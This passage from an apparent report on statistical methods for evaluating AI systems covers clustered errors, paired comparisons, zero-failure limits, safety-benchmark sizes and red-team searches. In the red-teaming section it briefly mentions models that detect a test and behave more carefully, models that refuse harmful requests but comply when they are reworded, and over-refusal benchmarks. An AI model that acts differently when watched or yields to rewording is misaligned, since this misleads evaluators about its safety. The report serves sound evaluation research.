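m is the number of items in each family, and ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the correlation between results in the same family. It is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. The formula comes from adding up the m results in a family. If each has a variance of V, the total has a variance of m × V, plus ρ × V for each of the m × (m − 1) ways to pair one item with another. That comes to m × V × (1 + (m − 1) × ρ), whereas independent items would give m × V.

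Suppose a test has 500 items in 20 families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 between items in the same family. The design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so the effective sample size is 500 / 3.4 = 147. At a score of 80%, the margin of error is 6.5 percentage points, compared with 3.5 if all 500 items were independent.

Writing more items for the same families does little to increase the effective sample. With 100 items in each of the 20 families, the test would have 2,000 items but an effective sample of only 183, and no number of extra items could raise it above 200. Adding 60 more families of 25 items would also bring the total to 2,000 but would raise the effective sample to 588.

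A tester can calculate a clustered standard error directly from the results, without estimating ρ:

1. Subtract the overall score from each item's result.
2. Add up these differences within each family, and square each family's total.
3. Add up the squares, take the square root and divide by the number of items.

Suppose the overall score is 80% and the assistant gets all ten questions about one leaflet wrong. Each result is 0.8 below the average, so the ten results add up to −8, which contributes 64 when squared. Ten unrelated wrong answers would contribute only 10 × 0.64 = 6.4. On a test with 2,500 questions, made by translating 250 originals into ten languages, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.62 points, against 0.86 from the ordinary formula. The 2,500 questions gave about as much information as 700 independent ones. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages,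 the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

Another method is the bootstrap, in which a computer draws a new set of items at random from the tested ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. When items are related, the computer has to draw whole families of them rather than single items. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) tested how language models reason in strategic games. Its bootstrap intervals from whole groups of trials were a median of 4.1 times as wide as Wilson intervals that ignored the groups.

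### When there are too few families

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested these corrections on a small mathematics model's answers to GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems made from templates by changing names and numbers. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems, varying how many templates they came from, and checked whether each interval contained the model's score on the whole set.

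| Source of the 100 problems | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage of ordinary 95% intervals | Coverage of bootstrap by template |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, one problem each | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 templates, two each | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 templates, five each | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 templates, ten each | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

The correlation within a template was about 0.74. By the design-effect formula, 100 problems from ten templates carry as much information as 13 independent ones. The ordinary interval had almost the same width in every row, so the tester could not have detected this loss of information from it.

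The bootstrap also fails when a test has very few families, because it can only resample those families. In a similar experiment on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software projects, the bootstrap's coverage was 53% with tasks from two projects and zero with tasks from one. Qiu proposes estimating the correlation from other data, such as earlier systems' results or a pilot with at least 15 families, and multiplying the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This gave coverage of 93% to 98% for mean accuracy on the GSM-Symbolic tests with repeated templates. Coverage was lower for success in at least one of 16 tries, at 76% with ten templates.

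The correlation depends on both the benchmark and the system. On SWE-bench Verified, the typical correlation within a project was only 0.037, and for most systems it was between 0.007 and 0.073. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random. Before testing a new system, the tester can use a typical value from earlier systems and then check it against the new results.

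Not every group of similar items is a family in this sense. If a test always includes the same number of questions from each subject, differences between subjects do not make scores vary more from one test to the next. Qiu showed this with mathematics problems in 35 combinations of subject and difficulty. Ordinary intervals contained the true score only 58% of the time when each test used all the problems from 12 combinations chosen at random, but 99% of the time when every test had the same mix. A standard should therefore specify which groups the tester draws at random, such as leaflets or templates, and apply the correction to those.

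### Combining scores from several tasks

An overall score for several tasks is a weighted average. If the tester drew the items for each task separately, its variance is:

variance of the overall score = sum of (weight² × variance of the task's score)

The shop's assistant was right on 95% of delivery requests and 70% of refund requests, so it scored 90% with weights based on use and 82.5% with equal weights. If the tester checked 160 delivery requests and 40 refund requests, the margin of error is 3.9 points for the 90% score and 7.3 points for the 82.5% score. The second margin is larger because equal weights give more influence to the small refund sample. The right weights depend on the claim being made, not on the margin of error.

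In *MÖVE*, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) tested 39 language models on summarising documents, answering questions and extracting topics for the German public sector. They gave each dataset equal weight within a task. Weighting by the number of items would have made the intervals 56–68% narrower, but the average would then have depended less on the smaller datasets that they had built from public-administration material. They kept equal weights because they cared more about that material and because models may have seen the older public datasets in training.

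The tester also has to decide whether the claim covers only the tested tasks or other tasks like them. Suppose a system scores 95%, 90%, 80%, 70% and 65% on five tasks with 200 items each. Its average is 80%, with a margin of 2.4 points for these five tasks. If the five are a sample from a wider range of tasks, the tester has only five observations. The standard deviation of the five scores is 12.7 points, which gives a standard error of 5.7. With so few observations, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.78, so the margin is about 16 points. Adding items to the five tasks would barely reduce it.

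### Comparing two systems

Suppose two systems answer the same 500 items, with these results:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 375 | 40 |
| A wrong | 25 | 60 |

A scores 83% and B scores 80%. The 435 items on which both are right or both are wrong do not affect the difference, which comes from the 40 that only A got right and the 25 that only B got right. The paired 95% margin of error is:

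1.96 × √(40 + 25 − (40 − 25)²/500) / 500 = 3.1 points

The interval for the difference of three points is therefore about −0.1 to 6.1 points. Since it includes zero, the comparison does not show that A is better. McNemar's test gives a similar result. If the systems were equally good, each of the 65 items that only one of them got right would be equally likely to favour A or B, and a split at least as uneven as 40 to 25 would occur about 8% of the time.

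If the tester had given each system a different 500 items, the variances of the two scores would simply add up:

1.96 × √(0.83 × 0.17/500 + 0.80 × 0.20/500) = 4.8 points

The interval would be −1.8 to 7.8 points. Using the same items for both systems makes the comparison more precise because a hard item usually lowers both scores, and this cancels out in the difference. Matching the paired margin with separate samples would take about 2.3 times as many items for each system. Miller calls the gain "free" because testers usually give every system the same questions. Testers need to keep the result for each item, because the paired calculation can't be done from the two total scores alone.

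People often compare systems by checking whether their separate intervals overlap, but this can miss a difference that a paired interval would show. In the example, the Wilson intervals overlap, at 79% to 86% for A and 76% to 83% for B. If A alone was right on 20 items, B alone on 5 and both on 395, the scores are still 83% and 80% and the separate intervals are the same. However, the paired interval for the difference is now 1.1 to 4.9 points, which is entirely above zero, so the test shows that A is better.

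Overlap between intervals is misleading even when the systems are scored on different items. If two intervals of equal width just touch, the scores are 2.8 standard errors of the difference apart, more than the 1.96 needed to exclude zero. Overlapping intervals therefore don't settle whether two systems differ, although a gap between the intervals is good evidence that they do.

A standard should also specify which test to use, and which version of it. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), two versions of McNemar's test gave p-values of 0.049 and 0.054 for the same pair of models. (A p-value is the chance of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the systems were equally good.) With the usual threshold of 0.05, a supplier could claim a significant difference by choosing the version after seeing the results. If the items come in families, the tester should calculate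 the clustered standard error from the differences between the two systems' results.

### How many items a comparison needs

Power is the chance that a test will detect a difference of a given size if one exists. For a paired comparison with 95% confidence and 80% power, the smallest difference that a test can reliably detect is:

detectable difference = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(d/n)

Here d is the share of items that only one system gets right. In the first example it was 65 out of 500, or 13%, so the detectable difference is 4.5 points. If A really is three points better than B, a test of 500 items has only a 46% chance of showing it. Rearranging the formula gives the number of items needed for 80% power:

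n = 2.80² × 0.13 / 0.03² ≈ 1,130

Miller calculates that detecting a three-point difference takes 969 items, under assumptions equivalent to a d of about 11%, and suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000 questions. The number of items needed rises with how often the two systems disagree, so the tester should estimate d from earlier results or a pilot.

*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) points out that the detectable difference is a planning tool, not the threshold for a significant result. In the first example, an observed difference of 3.2 points would have been enough to exclude zero. But if a test has low power, the differences that reach significance tend to be overestimates, because a difference usually has to be inflated by chance to be significant.

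The formula can also show in advance that a comparison is pointless. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in 12 languages and mixtures of them, has 322 items in its main test but only about 26 in each language. If two systems disagree on a quarter of the items, their scores in one language would need to be 34 points apart for the test to detect the difference reliably at a stricter 99% confidence. The benchmark therefore does not rank systems by language. *MedHELM* (2025), a collection of medical benchmarks, lists an average detectable difference for each one. On a scale from 0 to 1, this is 0.008 for one benchmark and 0.087 for another, so a gap of 0.03 could be informative on the first and close to meaningless on the second.

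When items are related, the sample size n should be the number of families of related items. *EngTrace* (2025), for example, has 2,250 engineering questions made from 150 templates, and bases its detectable differences on the 150 template averages.

Failing to find a difference does not show that two systems are equally good. If the shop wants to replace its assistant with a cheaper version that performs within two points of the original, it needs an equivalence test. The cheaper version passes only if the data rule out a drop or gain of more than two points. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) calculates that this takes 2,164 items on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge, and 749 on GPQA, the science questions. MMLU needs more because compressing a model changed its results on 14% of the items, compared with about 5% on GPQA.

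Even those figures look too low. They match a formula that gives an 80% chance of ruling out a large drop and an 80% chance of ruling out a large gain, but the chance of ruling out both is only about 60%. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 3,000 items for MMLU, even if the two versions are equally accurate.

### Many comparisons and the best of many runs

A ranking of ten systems involves 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good and the tester compared each pair at the 5% level, about two pairs would appear to differ on average. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. Holm's correction is less strict and gives the same protection against any false finding. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/45, the second with 0.05/44 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

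Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, applied Holm's correction to published MMLU scores for nine models. The test has 14,042 questions, and the scores ranged from 69.4% to 89.9%. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking (0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points) were not significant after correcting for all 36 pairs, though each would have been significant at the 5% level as the only comparison. Only total scores were public, so Chandrahas had to treat them as coming from separate samples. A paired analysis might well have shown some of these three gaps to be significant.

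Correcting for multiple comparisons matters less when the gaps between scores are large. On *PolyRoute*'s leaderboard, 55 of 78 pairs of entries differed significantly at the 1% level, and 48 of them still did after a Bonferroni correction.

When many systems or prompts are tested, the highest score tends to be too high, and its interval is then too high as well. Suppose ten systems each have a true accuracy of 80%, and each takes a separate test of 500 items. The whole interval lies above the true accuracy about 2.5% of the time for a system picked in advance, but about 22% of the time for the system with the highest score. The same applies if a supplier tests one system on ten fresh samples and submits the best result.

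As with tuning, the remedy is to retest the winner on new items. Failing that, the supplier should report every run, or at least the number of runs.

### Intervals for ranks

A system's rank can have an interval too. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, build one from paired tests with Holm's correction. For each system, they count how many others are significantly better and how many are significantly worse. In a ranking of 15 systems, if two are significantly better than a given system and nine are significantly worse, its interval runs from third to sixth place.

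They applied the method to 15 models on MMLU, with 100 questions from each of its 57 subjects and 100 wordings of the prompt. The results depended on what they counted as one observation:

| One observation is | Number of observations | The ranking covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question with one prompt wording | 570,000 | These questions and wordings | The models were clearly separated |
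| The average for one prompt wording | 100 | Other wordings | Almost the same |
| The average for one subject | 57 | Other subjects | Many ranks overlapped; three models could be fourth |

The three analyses gave identical scores and differed only in their margins of error. Using 57 wordings instead of 100 gave much the same ranks, so the overlap between subjects was not simply due to having fewer observations. The models' relative strengths varied more between subjects than between wordings. A buyer with a new subject in mind should therefore rely on the wider intervals, although the 57 subjects were not a random sample of all subjects.

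When applied to single subjects, the test found several distinct groups of models in clinical knowledge but almost no differences between models in virology. Neuhof and Benjamini also tried ignoring differences of less than two points in accuracy. Ranks then overlapped even in the analysis with 570,000 observations, because many of the differences detected there were too small to matter in practice.

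Most of their intervals have 95% coverage for one model at a time. A reader who picks out the leader after seeing the ranking needs intervals that are all correct together in 95% of tests. These intervals are wider because they include a correction for comparing every pair of models at once.

When many ranks overlap, reporting tiers is more accurate. For each task in MÖVE, Dalerci and colleagues counted how many of the 39 models had intervals overlapping the leader's.

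| Task | Models in the top tier | Neighbouring ranks with separate intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising | 1 | 7 of 38 |
| Answering questions | 16 | 2 of 38 |
| Extracting topics | 7 | 1 of 38 |
| All three combined | 10 | 6 of 38 |

The data do not quite support the suggestion by Dalerci and colleagues that an office could choose among the 16 leading models for answering questions on other grounds, such as energy use, without losing quality. The top tier contains the models that the test could not distinguish from the leader, and some of them may be noticeably worse. Dalerci and colleagues judged the models by whether their intervals overlapped. A paired test would probably have produced smaller tiers, because the models had answered the same questions. The tiers also depend on how the datasets are weighted. When they are weighted by size, the top tier shrinks from 16 models to 4 for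 answering questions and from 7 to 1 for extracting topics.

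## What a test with no failures shows

Suppose a tester checks 520 randomly chosen answers from the shop's assistant for dangerous advice and finds none. The observed failure rate is zero, but an assistant that gives dangerous advice in one of every 500 answers on average would still have a 35% chance of producing no failures in 520. A test with no failures can therefore only set an upper confidence limit, which is the highest failure rate still compatible with the result at the stated confidence.

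### The exact limit and the rule of three

If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 520 trials with no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.57%. If the shop receives two million requests a year, the result is compatible with up to about 11,500 dangerous answers a year.

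Taking logarithms gives a simpler version. The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small, so the limit is about 3/n. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who have not yet seen a serious complication, as long as they have more than 30 cases. With ten cases, the rule gives 30% and the exact formula gives 26%. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, as noted in a NIST (2015) presentation on biometric testing.

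A test with no failures rules out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would have produced about three or more failures on average. Showing at that confidence that the failure rate is below 1% takes 299 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995.

This limit puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side. The Clopper–Pearson interval in the previous section puts 2.5% on each side, and its upper end for 520 trials with no failures is 0.71%. A standard therefore has to state whether its limit is one-sided or two-sided.

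Independence between items matters as much here as for any other score. If the 520 items came in 52 families that always passed or failed together, the limit would be 5.6%. The limit also covers only failures the grader can detect.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that adding up limits gives a total that is too pessimistic. Suppose the tester checks the same 520 answers for ten kinds of harm and finds none. Each kind has a limit of 0.57%, and the ten limits add up to 5.7%. But none of the 520 answers contained harm of any kind, so the limit for all ten together is still 0.57%.

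### When failures do occur

One failure in n trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate from about 3/n to 4.7/n, and two failures raise it to 6.3/n. One failure in 520 trials gives a limit of 0.9%. These limits may be enough to show that a rate is low, but estimating the rate itself requires many more failures.

*Biometric Testing Best Practices*, a guide to testing fingerprint readers and similar systems, gives a "rule of 30" that it credits to George Doddington. After seeing at least 30 errors, a tester can be 90% confident that the true error rate is within 30% of the observed rate. A count of x rare errors has a standard deviation of about √x, or 1/√x as a share of the count. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations each way, so the margin for 30 errors is 1.645/√30, or about 30% of the count. With 30 errors in 3,000 trials, the observed rate is 1% and the interval runs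 from 0.7% to 1.3%.

| Failure rate | Clean trials needed to rule it out | Trials that would produce about 30 failures at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 300 |
| 1% | 299 | 3,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 30,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 300,000 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 3,000,000 |

The NIST presentation warns against reading the rule as an instruction to keep testing until 30 errors appear, because the tester could not then know the size of the test in advance. The tester can instead use the expected error rate to fix the number of trials before starting. The guide calls both rules over-optimistic for biometrics, since a tester learns less from ten attempts by each of 100 people than from one attempt by each of 1,000. Certifiers still use them. FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2021), for example, includes a rule-of-three table for the rate at which a device accepts the wrong person.

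### How far a clean result should change someone's mind

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, published in July 2026, Kaur uses a likelihood ratio to measure how strongly a clean result favours one failure rate over another. It compares the chance of the result under two possible rates:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − higher rate) / (1 − lower rate)]^n

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to either 1% or 0.5% of prompts. At the 1% rate, it has a 0.5% chance of giving no harmful answers to 520 prompts. At the 0.5% rate, the chance is 7.4%, about 14 times as high. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before a test with no failures should now favour the lower one by about 14 to 1.

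The table repeats the comparison for rarer harms, always between a rate and half that rate. The last column shows the effect of exactly one harmful answer in 520.

| Rates compared | 520 clean answers favour the lower rate by | One harmful answer in 520 favours |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 13.7 to 1 | the lower rate, 6.8 to 1 |
| 0.5% and 0.25% | 3.7 to 1 | the lower rate, 1.8 to 1 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1.3 to 1 | the higher rate, 1.5 to 1 |
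| 0.01% and 0.005% | 1.03 to 1 | the higher rate, 1.9 to 1 |

When harm is rare, a clean result is almost as likely from the worse model as from the better one, so it is weak evidence of which one was tested. Kaur calculates that, with 520 prompts, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure if the worse model's rate of harm is above 0.13%, and weaker if it is below.

Above about 0.27%, one failure in 520 also favours the lower rate, because even the better model would be expected to fail nearly once or more. Between 0.13% and 0.27%, and only there, the two results favour different rates and the clean result is the stronger evidence. A reproducible failure also proves that the model can give the harmful answer, while no number of clean trials can prove that it cannot.

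The likelihood ratio also gives the lowest harm rate for which a clean test of affordable size can provide a chosen strength of evidence:

lowest rate ≈ ln(required odds) / (N × (1 − r))

N is the largest number of independent trials the tester can feasibly run, and r is the lower rate divided by the higher one. Kaur assumes that no one could feasibly run more than 100,000 trials and again compares each rate with half of it. The rate then has to be at least 0.0014%, or one in 72,000, to shift the odds by a factor of two, and at least one in 22,000 to shift them by a factor of ten. If the rate is below the minimum, a passive test, which runs a fixed list of prompts without adapting to the answers, cannot give the required evidence even if every answer is clean.

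The boundary depends on the assumptions. A developer who ran a million independent trials would lower it tenfold. A stricter marking rule that also counts borderline answers would raise the harm rate, possibly above the boundary, but the test would then measure something broader. Kaur does not claim that any particular kind of harm falls below the boundary, because nobody has reliable figures for the rarest ones.

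### Eight safety benchmarks

Kaur applied these calculations to eight published test suites. The smallest was XSTest, with 250 prompts, and the largest was a 2,100-prompt subset of SafetyBench. The eight included two widely used collections of harmful requests, AdvBench (520 prompts) and HarmBench (400).

If a model answers 1% of prompts harmfully, seven of the eight suites have enough prompts to keep its chance of showing no harmful answers below 5%. At a rate of 0.1%, none of them does. A model with that rate would get through AdvBench without a harmful answer 59% of the time, and through the 313 prompts of another suite, StrongREJECT, 73% of the time. Even with 2,100 prompts, it would give no harmful answers 12% of the time.

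Comparing two models is harder. If one gives harmful answers at a rate of 1% and the other at 0.5%, the suites have a 15% to 59% chance of detecting the difference. An 80% chance of detecting it would take about 3,700 prompts for each model.

The audit used only the number of prompts in each suite. Kaur assumed the same harm rates for all eight suites, based on sparse published estimates, and treated the prompts as independent. Many prompts in such collections are variations on a few templates, which makes a result with no failures more likely at any given harm rate. The suites also measure different things, since XSTest's 250 prompts are safe requests used to check whether a model refuses too much, while SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. The figures therefore show what tests of these sizes could establish, but they cannot be used to rank the suites.

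Kaur argues that a clean result on a safety benchmark can be strong evidence about common failures. A developer whose model gives no harmful answers to AdvBench has good evidence against a harm rate of 1%, provided that the prompts were independent and the model had not learned to refuse those specific prompts. Kaur wrote the paper partly to answer the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless, but accepts critics' points that researchers rarely measure attack success in comparable ways and that a model may refuse a harmful request but comply when someone rewords it.

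The calculation supports a claim of a low failure rate for prompts like those in the benchmark. The critics' objection about other prompts still stands, because finding no failures on one kind of prompt sets no limit on the failure rate for another. A supplier can reasonably claim a low rate of harmful answers to a named kind of request, but "no harmful outputs observed" is too vague to support a claim about safety in general.

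### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Engineers faced the same limit long before language models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered systems such as flight controls, where the target can be less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this takes three billion hours without a failure, or 34 years on 10,000 machines. Butler and Finelli also examined a common shortcut, in which several teams write separate versions of the software and the system uses the majority output. The combined failure rate is tiny if the versions fail independently. But versions can share a mistake, and showing that they almost never do takes as much testing as showing that the original target was met.

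Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They showed that, without other evidence about a system, a period without failures gives only about an even chance that the next period of the same length will also be free of failures. After 520 answers without a failure, the shop would therefore have about an even chance of another 520, but no grounds for confidence about the next two million. Littlewood and Strigini thought that evidence from design reviews, proofs and similar products could add some confidence, but not enough to close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

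*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the calculation to self-driving cars. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Estimating a death rate of this size to within 20% would require observing 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet about 400 years. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles could be enough to show an acceptable injury rate.

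Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe in this way before releasing them. Developers of widely used language models have a similar problem. A model that handles a billion requests a day and fails once in every 100 million would still fail ten times a day, and ruling out that failure rate takes about 300 million trials without a failure.

### What driving records now show

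By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas. The company reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

The company's more detailed figures, which cover 220.6 million miles up to March 2026, imply about three such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 50. The 95% interval for a count of three extends only to about nine, so chance cannot plausibly explain the difference. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a large difference for crashes in general. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers.

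Waymo states that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes alone. At the national rate, human drivers would have been involved in about three deaths over 270 million miles, so Waymo's record would barely be long enough even with no deaths. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. The title *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) remains fair for deaths but is hard to defend for injuries in the places where Waymo operates.

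The claim applies only to the places where Waymo's cars have driven. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped, whereas the national death rate covers every kind of road. Waymo's totals also combine all versions of its software. Its cars drove about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, and at that pace a single version would need more than 16 months to cover 275 million miles.

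Waymo's record does not contradict Kalra and Paddock, because most of the miles came after the company opened its service to the public. Testing to a standard that applies before release has to produce more information from fewer trials, and every method of doing so requires an extra assumption.

### Testing the likeliest failures more often

Importance sampling, which draws suspicious items more often and gives their results less weight, can save a great deal of work when the test finds failures. With a clean result, however, there are no failures to weight, and the estimate is zero whatever the weights were. The upper limit then depends on W, the largest weight of any item:

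upper limit ≈ 3W / n

This is because, if the overall failure rate is p, each trial has at least a p/W chance of failing. Suppose the shop suspects one type of message, which makes up 1% of use, and the tester spends half of 3,000 trials on that type. Every other message then has a weight of 0.99/0.5, or 1.98. If no trial fails, the upper limit on the overall failure rate is 0.2%, twice the 0.1% limit from 3,000 ordinary trials.

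If the shop assumes that all failures occur in the suspicious 1% of messages, the limit from the same test falls to 0.002%. This hundredfold improvement comes entirely from the assumption, and the limit would be wrong if even one kind of failure occurred among the other messages. A standard should therefore accept the lower figure only with separate evidence about where failures can occur.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

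A prompt that has never produced a harmful answer may still have a small chance of doing so. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured this chance for each prompt in a small test and used the highest values to predict what would happen with many more prompts.

Researchers found that the riskiest prompt's chance of producing a harmful answer tends to follow a regular curve as the number of prompts grows. In an invented example, that chance is one in 100 million for the riskiest of 10 prompts, one in 10,000 for the riskiest of 100, and one in 100 for the riskiest of 1,000. The number of zeros halves each time, from eight to four to two. If the pattern continues, the riskiest of 10,000 prompts will have a one in 10 chance, and the riskiest of 100,000 about one in three. A tester could predict this serious risk from 1,000 prompts, even if every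 answer in the test had been harmless.

The method converts each chance p into a score, −ln(−ln p). It plots the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high, then extends a straight line through the points. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, predicts such a line for many distributions.

For the main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They then used 100 to 1,000 of the requests to forecast the results for larger numbers, up to 90,000 or more. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and versions of both without the final stages of training. To keep costs down, they mostly calculated the probability that a model would produce one fixed harmful sentence or keyword, instead of generating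 whole answers.

The table shows the typical error as a factor, so 10 means a forecast was ten times too high or too low. The simpler method fits a bell curve to all the scores.

| Quantity forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Bell curve through all the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm from the riskiest prompt | 50 | 250 |
| Share of prompts whose chance of harm exceeds a set level | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
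| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test prompts | 20 | 300 |

For the riskiest prompt, 72% of the line method's forecasts were within a factor of ten. Since the typical error was a factor of 50, some of the rest must have been off by a factor of a thousand or more. But many of the chances were tiny, and the average absolute error was less than two percentage points. The line method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

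A smaller experiment came closer to a practical test. The researchers used Claude 3.5 Haiku to generate at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and looked for a keyword anywhere in each answer. Forecasts of the highest chance that any prompt would produce the keyword were off by a factor of about 1.5. In 75% of cases the method correctly predicted when that chance would exceed 50%, though the experiment took at least a million answers.

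The method assumes that the later prompts come from the same population as the test prompts, and that the curve keeps its shape beyond the range of the test. The first assumption fails if users invent a new kind of attack. The second can fail because ten prompts determine the whole line, and a different sample might contain none from the group that causes the worst failures. Jones and colleagues never extrapolated beyond about a thousand times the size of the test, so nobody has checked whether the pattern holds for billions of requests. They gave no margin of error for individual forecasts. A tester could use the method to decide where to look next, but it is not yet precise enough to certify a very low failure rate.

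### Searching for failures

In red teaming, people or programs try to make a system fail, often by adjusting each attempt based on the system's last answer. If a skilled search finds no failures, this can be much stronger evidence than finding none on random prompts.

The strength of the evidence from an unsuccessful search depends on how often the search would succeed against unsafe models and how often against acceptable ones. Suppose it would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. It would then fail against 10% of unsafe models and 90% of acceptable ones, so an unsuccessful search is nine times as likely with an acceptable model as with an unsafe one. Kaur calculates that a passive test would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful output to provide equally strong evidence when comparing harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. If the search would instead succeed against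 85% of acceptable models, the ratio would fall from 9 to 1.5, so a high success rate against unsafe models is not enough to make a search informative.

The added assumption is that the search would probably have worked on an unsafe model. Testers can check this by running the search on models known to have the dangerous ability. By the exact formula for clean results, ten successes out of ten support a success rate of only 74% or more. Using 74% instead of 90% lowers the 9 to 1 ratio to about 3.5 to 1. The check also fails if the failure is harder to find in the model under test than in the known examples, for instance because the model detects the test and behaves more carefully.

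A search that finds failures does not give a failure rate, and neither does a set of hand-picked cases. Jones and colleagues point out that an optimised search can find behaviour too rare to occur in practice, and can miss behaviour it was not set up to look for. A standard can still require developers to fix or explain every failure that a search finds.

### Using earlier evidence

Before the test, the shop may have reasons to expect a low failure rate, such as results from similar assistants or a review of the safeguards. A Bayesian calculation accounts for these reasons through the prior.

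The choice of prior matters most when the test finds no failures. After 520 clean trials, a prior that treats all failure rates as equally plausible gives a 95% upper limit of 0.57%. The Jeffreys prior, also commonly used by testers who claim no earlier knowledge, gives 0.37%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that such disagreements are a reason to use the available information openly, and that it is "better to be candid than conservative". A deliberately high limit can distort any later calculation that treats it as a realistic estimate.

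For a standard, the obvious risk is that a supplier chooses a favourable prior. A conservative Bayesian calculation reduces this risk by asking for only one prior claim, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is 0.01% or lower. It then assumes the worst about everything else. To show that the rate is at most 0.1%, it puts the 80% exactly at 0.01% and the other 20% just above 0.1%, where a clean result is most likely to mislead. The odds after the test are:

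(0.80 / 0.20) × (0.9999 / 0.999)^n

The second part is a likelihood ratio like Kaur's, but inverted. The tester needs odds of 19 to 1 for 95% confidence.

| Confidence before the test that the rate is 0.01% or lower | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence that it is 0.1% or lower |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |

Weak earlier evidence does not reduce the number of trials. Even with 50% confidence from earlier evidence, the tester needs more trials than the 2,995 in the ordinary calculation, although the two figures answer slightly different questions because the Bayesian result is a probability that the claim is true. The tester can skip most of the trials if the earlier evidence is strong, but the result then depends heavily on that evidence. If the shop claimed 90% confidence when the evidence justified only 50%, its 830 trials without a failure would give 68%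 confidence instead of 95%, and the tester could not discover the overstatement from the trials.

Earlier results can also mislead if they come from an old version of the assistant, or if the same results are counted in both the prior and the new data. A standard that allows this method should require someone other than the supplier to set the prior before the test and explain the figure in writing. It should also require the limit calculated without the prior to appear beside the result.

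## Setting a pass mark

A requirement such as "the failure rate must be below 1%" is about the system's true failure rate, which nobody can observe. The tester has only a result, such as 12 failures in 2,000 trials, so a standard also has to state which results count as a pass.

Metrology, the science of measurement, has standard terms for this, set out in the guide *Evaluation of measurement data* (International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), 2012; also known as JCGM 106). The tolerance limit is the bound on the true value, here 1%. The acceptance limit is the bound on the measured value, and a guard band is any gap between the two limits. A decision rule is a written rule that takes measurement uncertainty into account when accepting or rejecting something.

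### Three rules for one requirement

Suppose a tester runs 2,000 independent trials and marks every output without error. The last three columns show how often a system would pass, depending on its true failure rate.

| Rule | Failures allowed | True rate 0.5% | True rate 1% | True rate 1.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rate below 1% | 19 | over 99% | 47% | 18% |
| 95% upper confidence limit below 1% | 12 | 79% | 4% | 0.5% |
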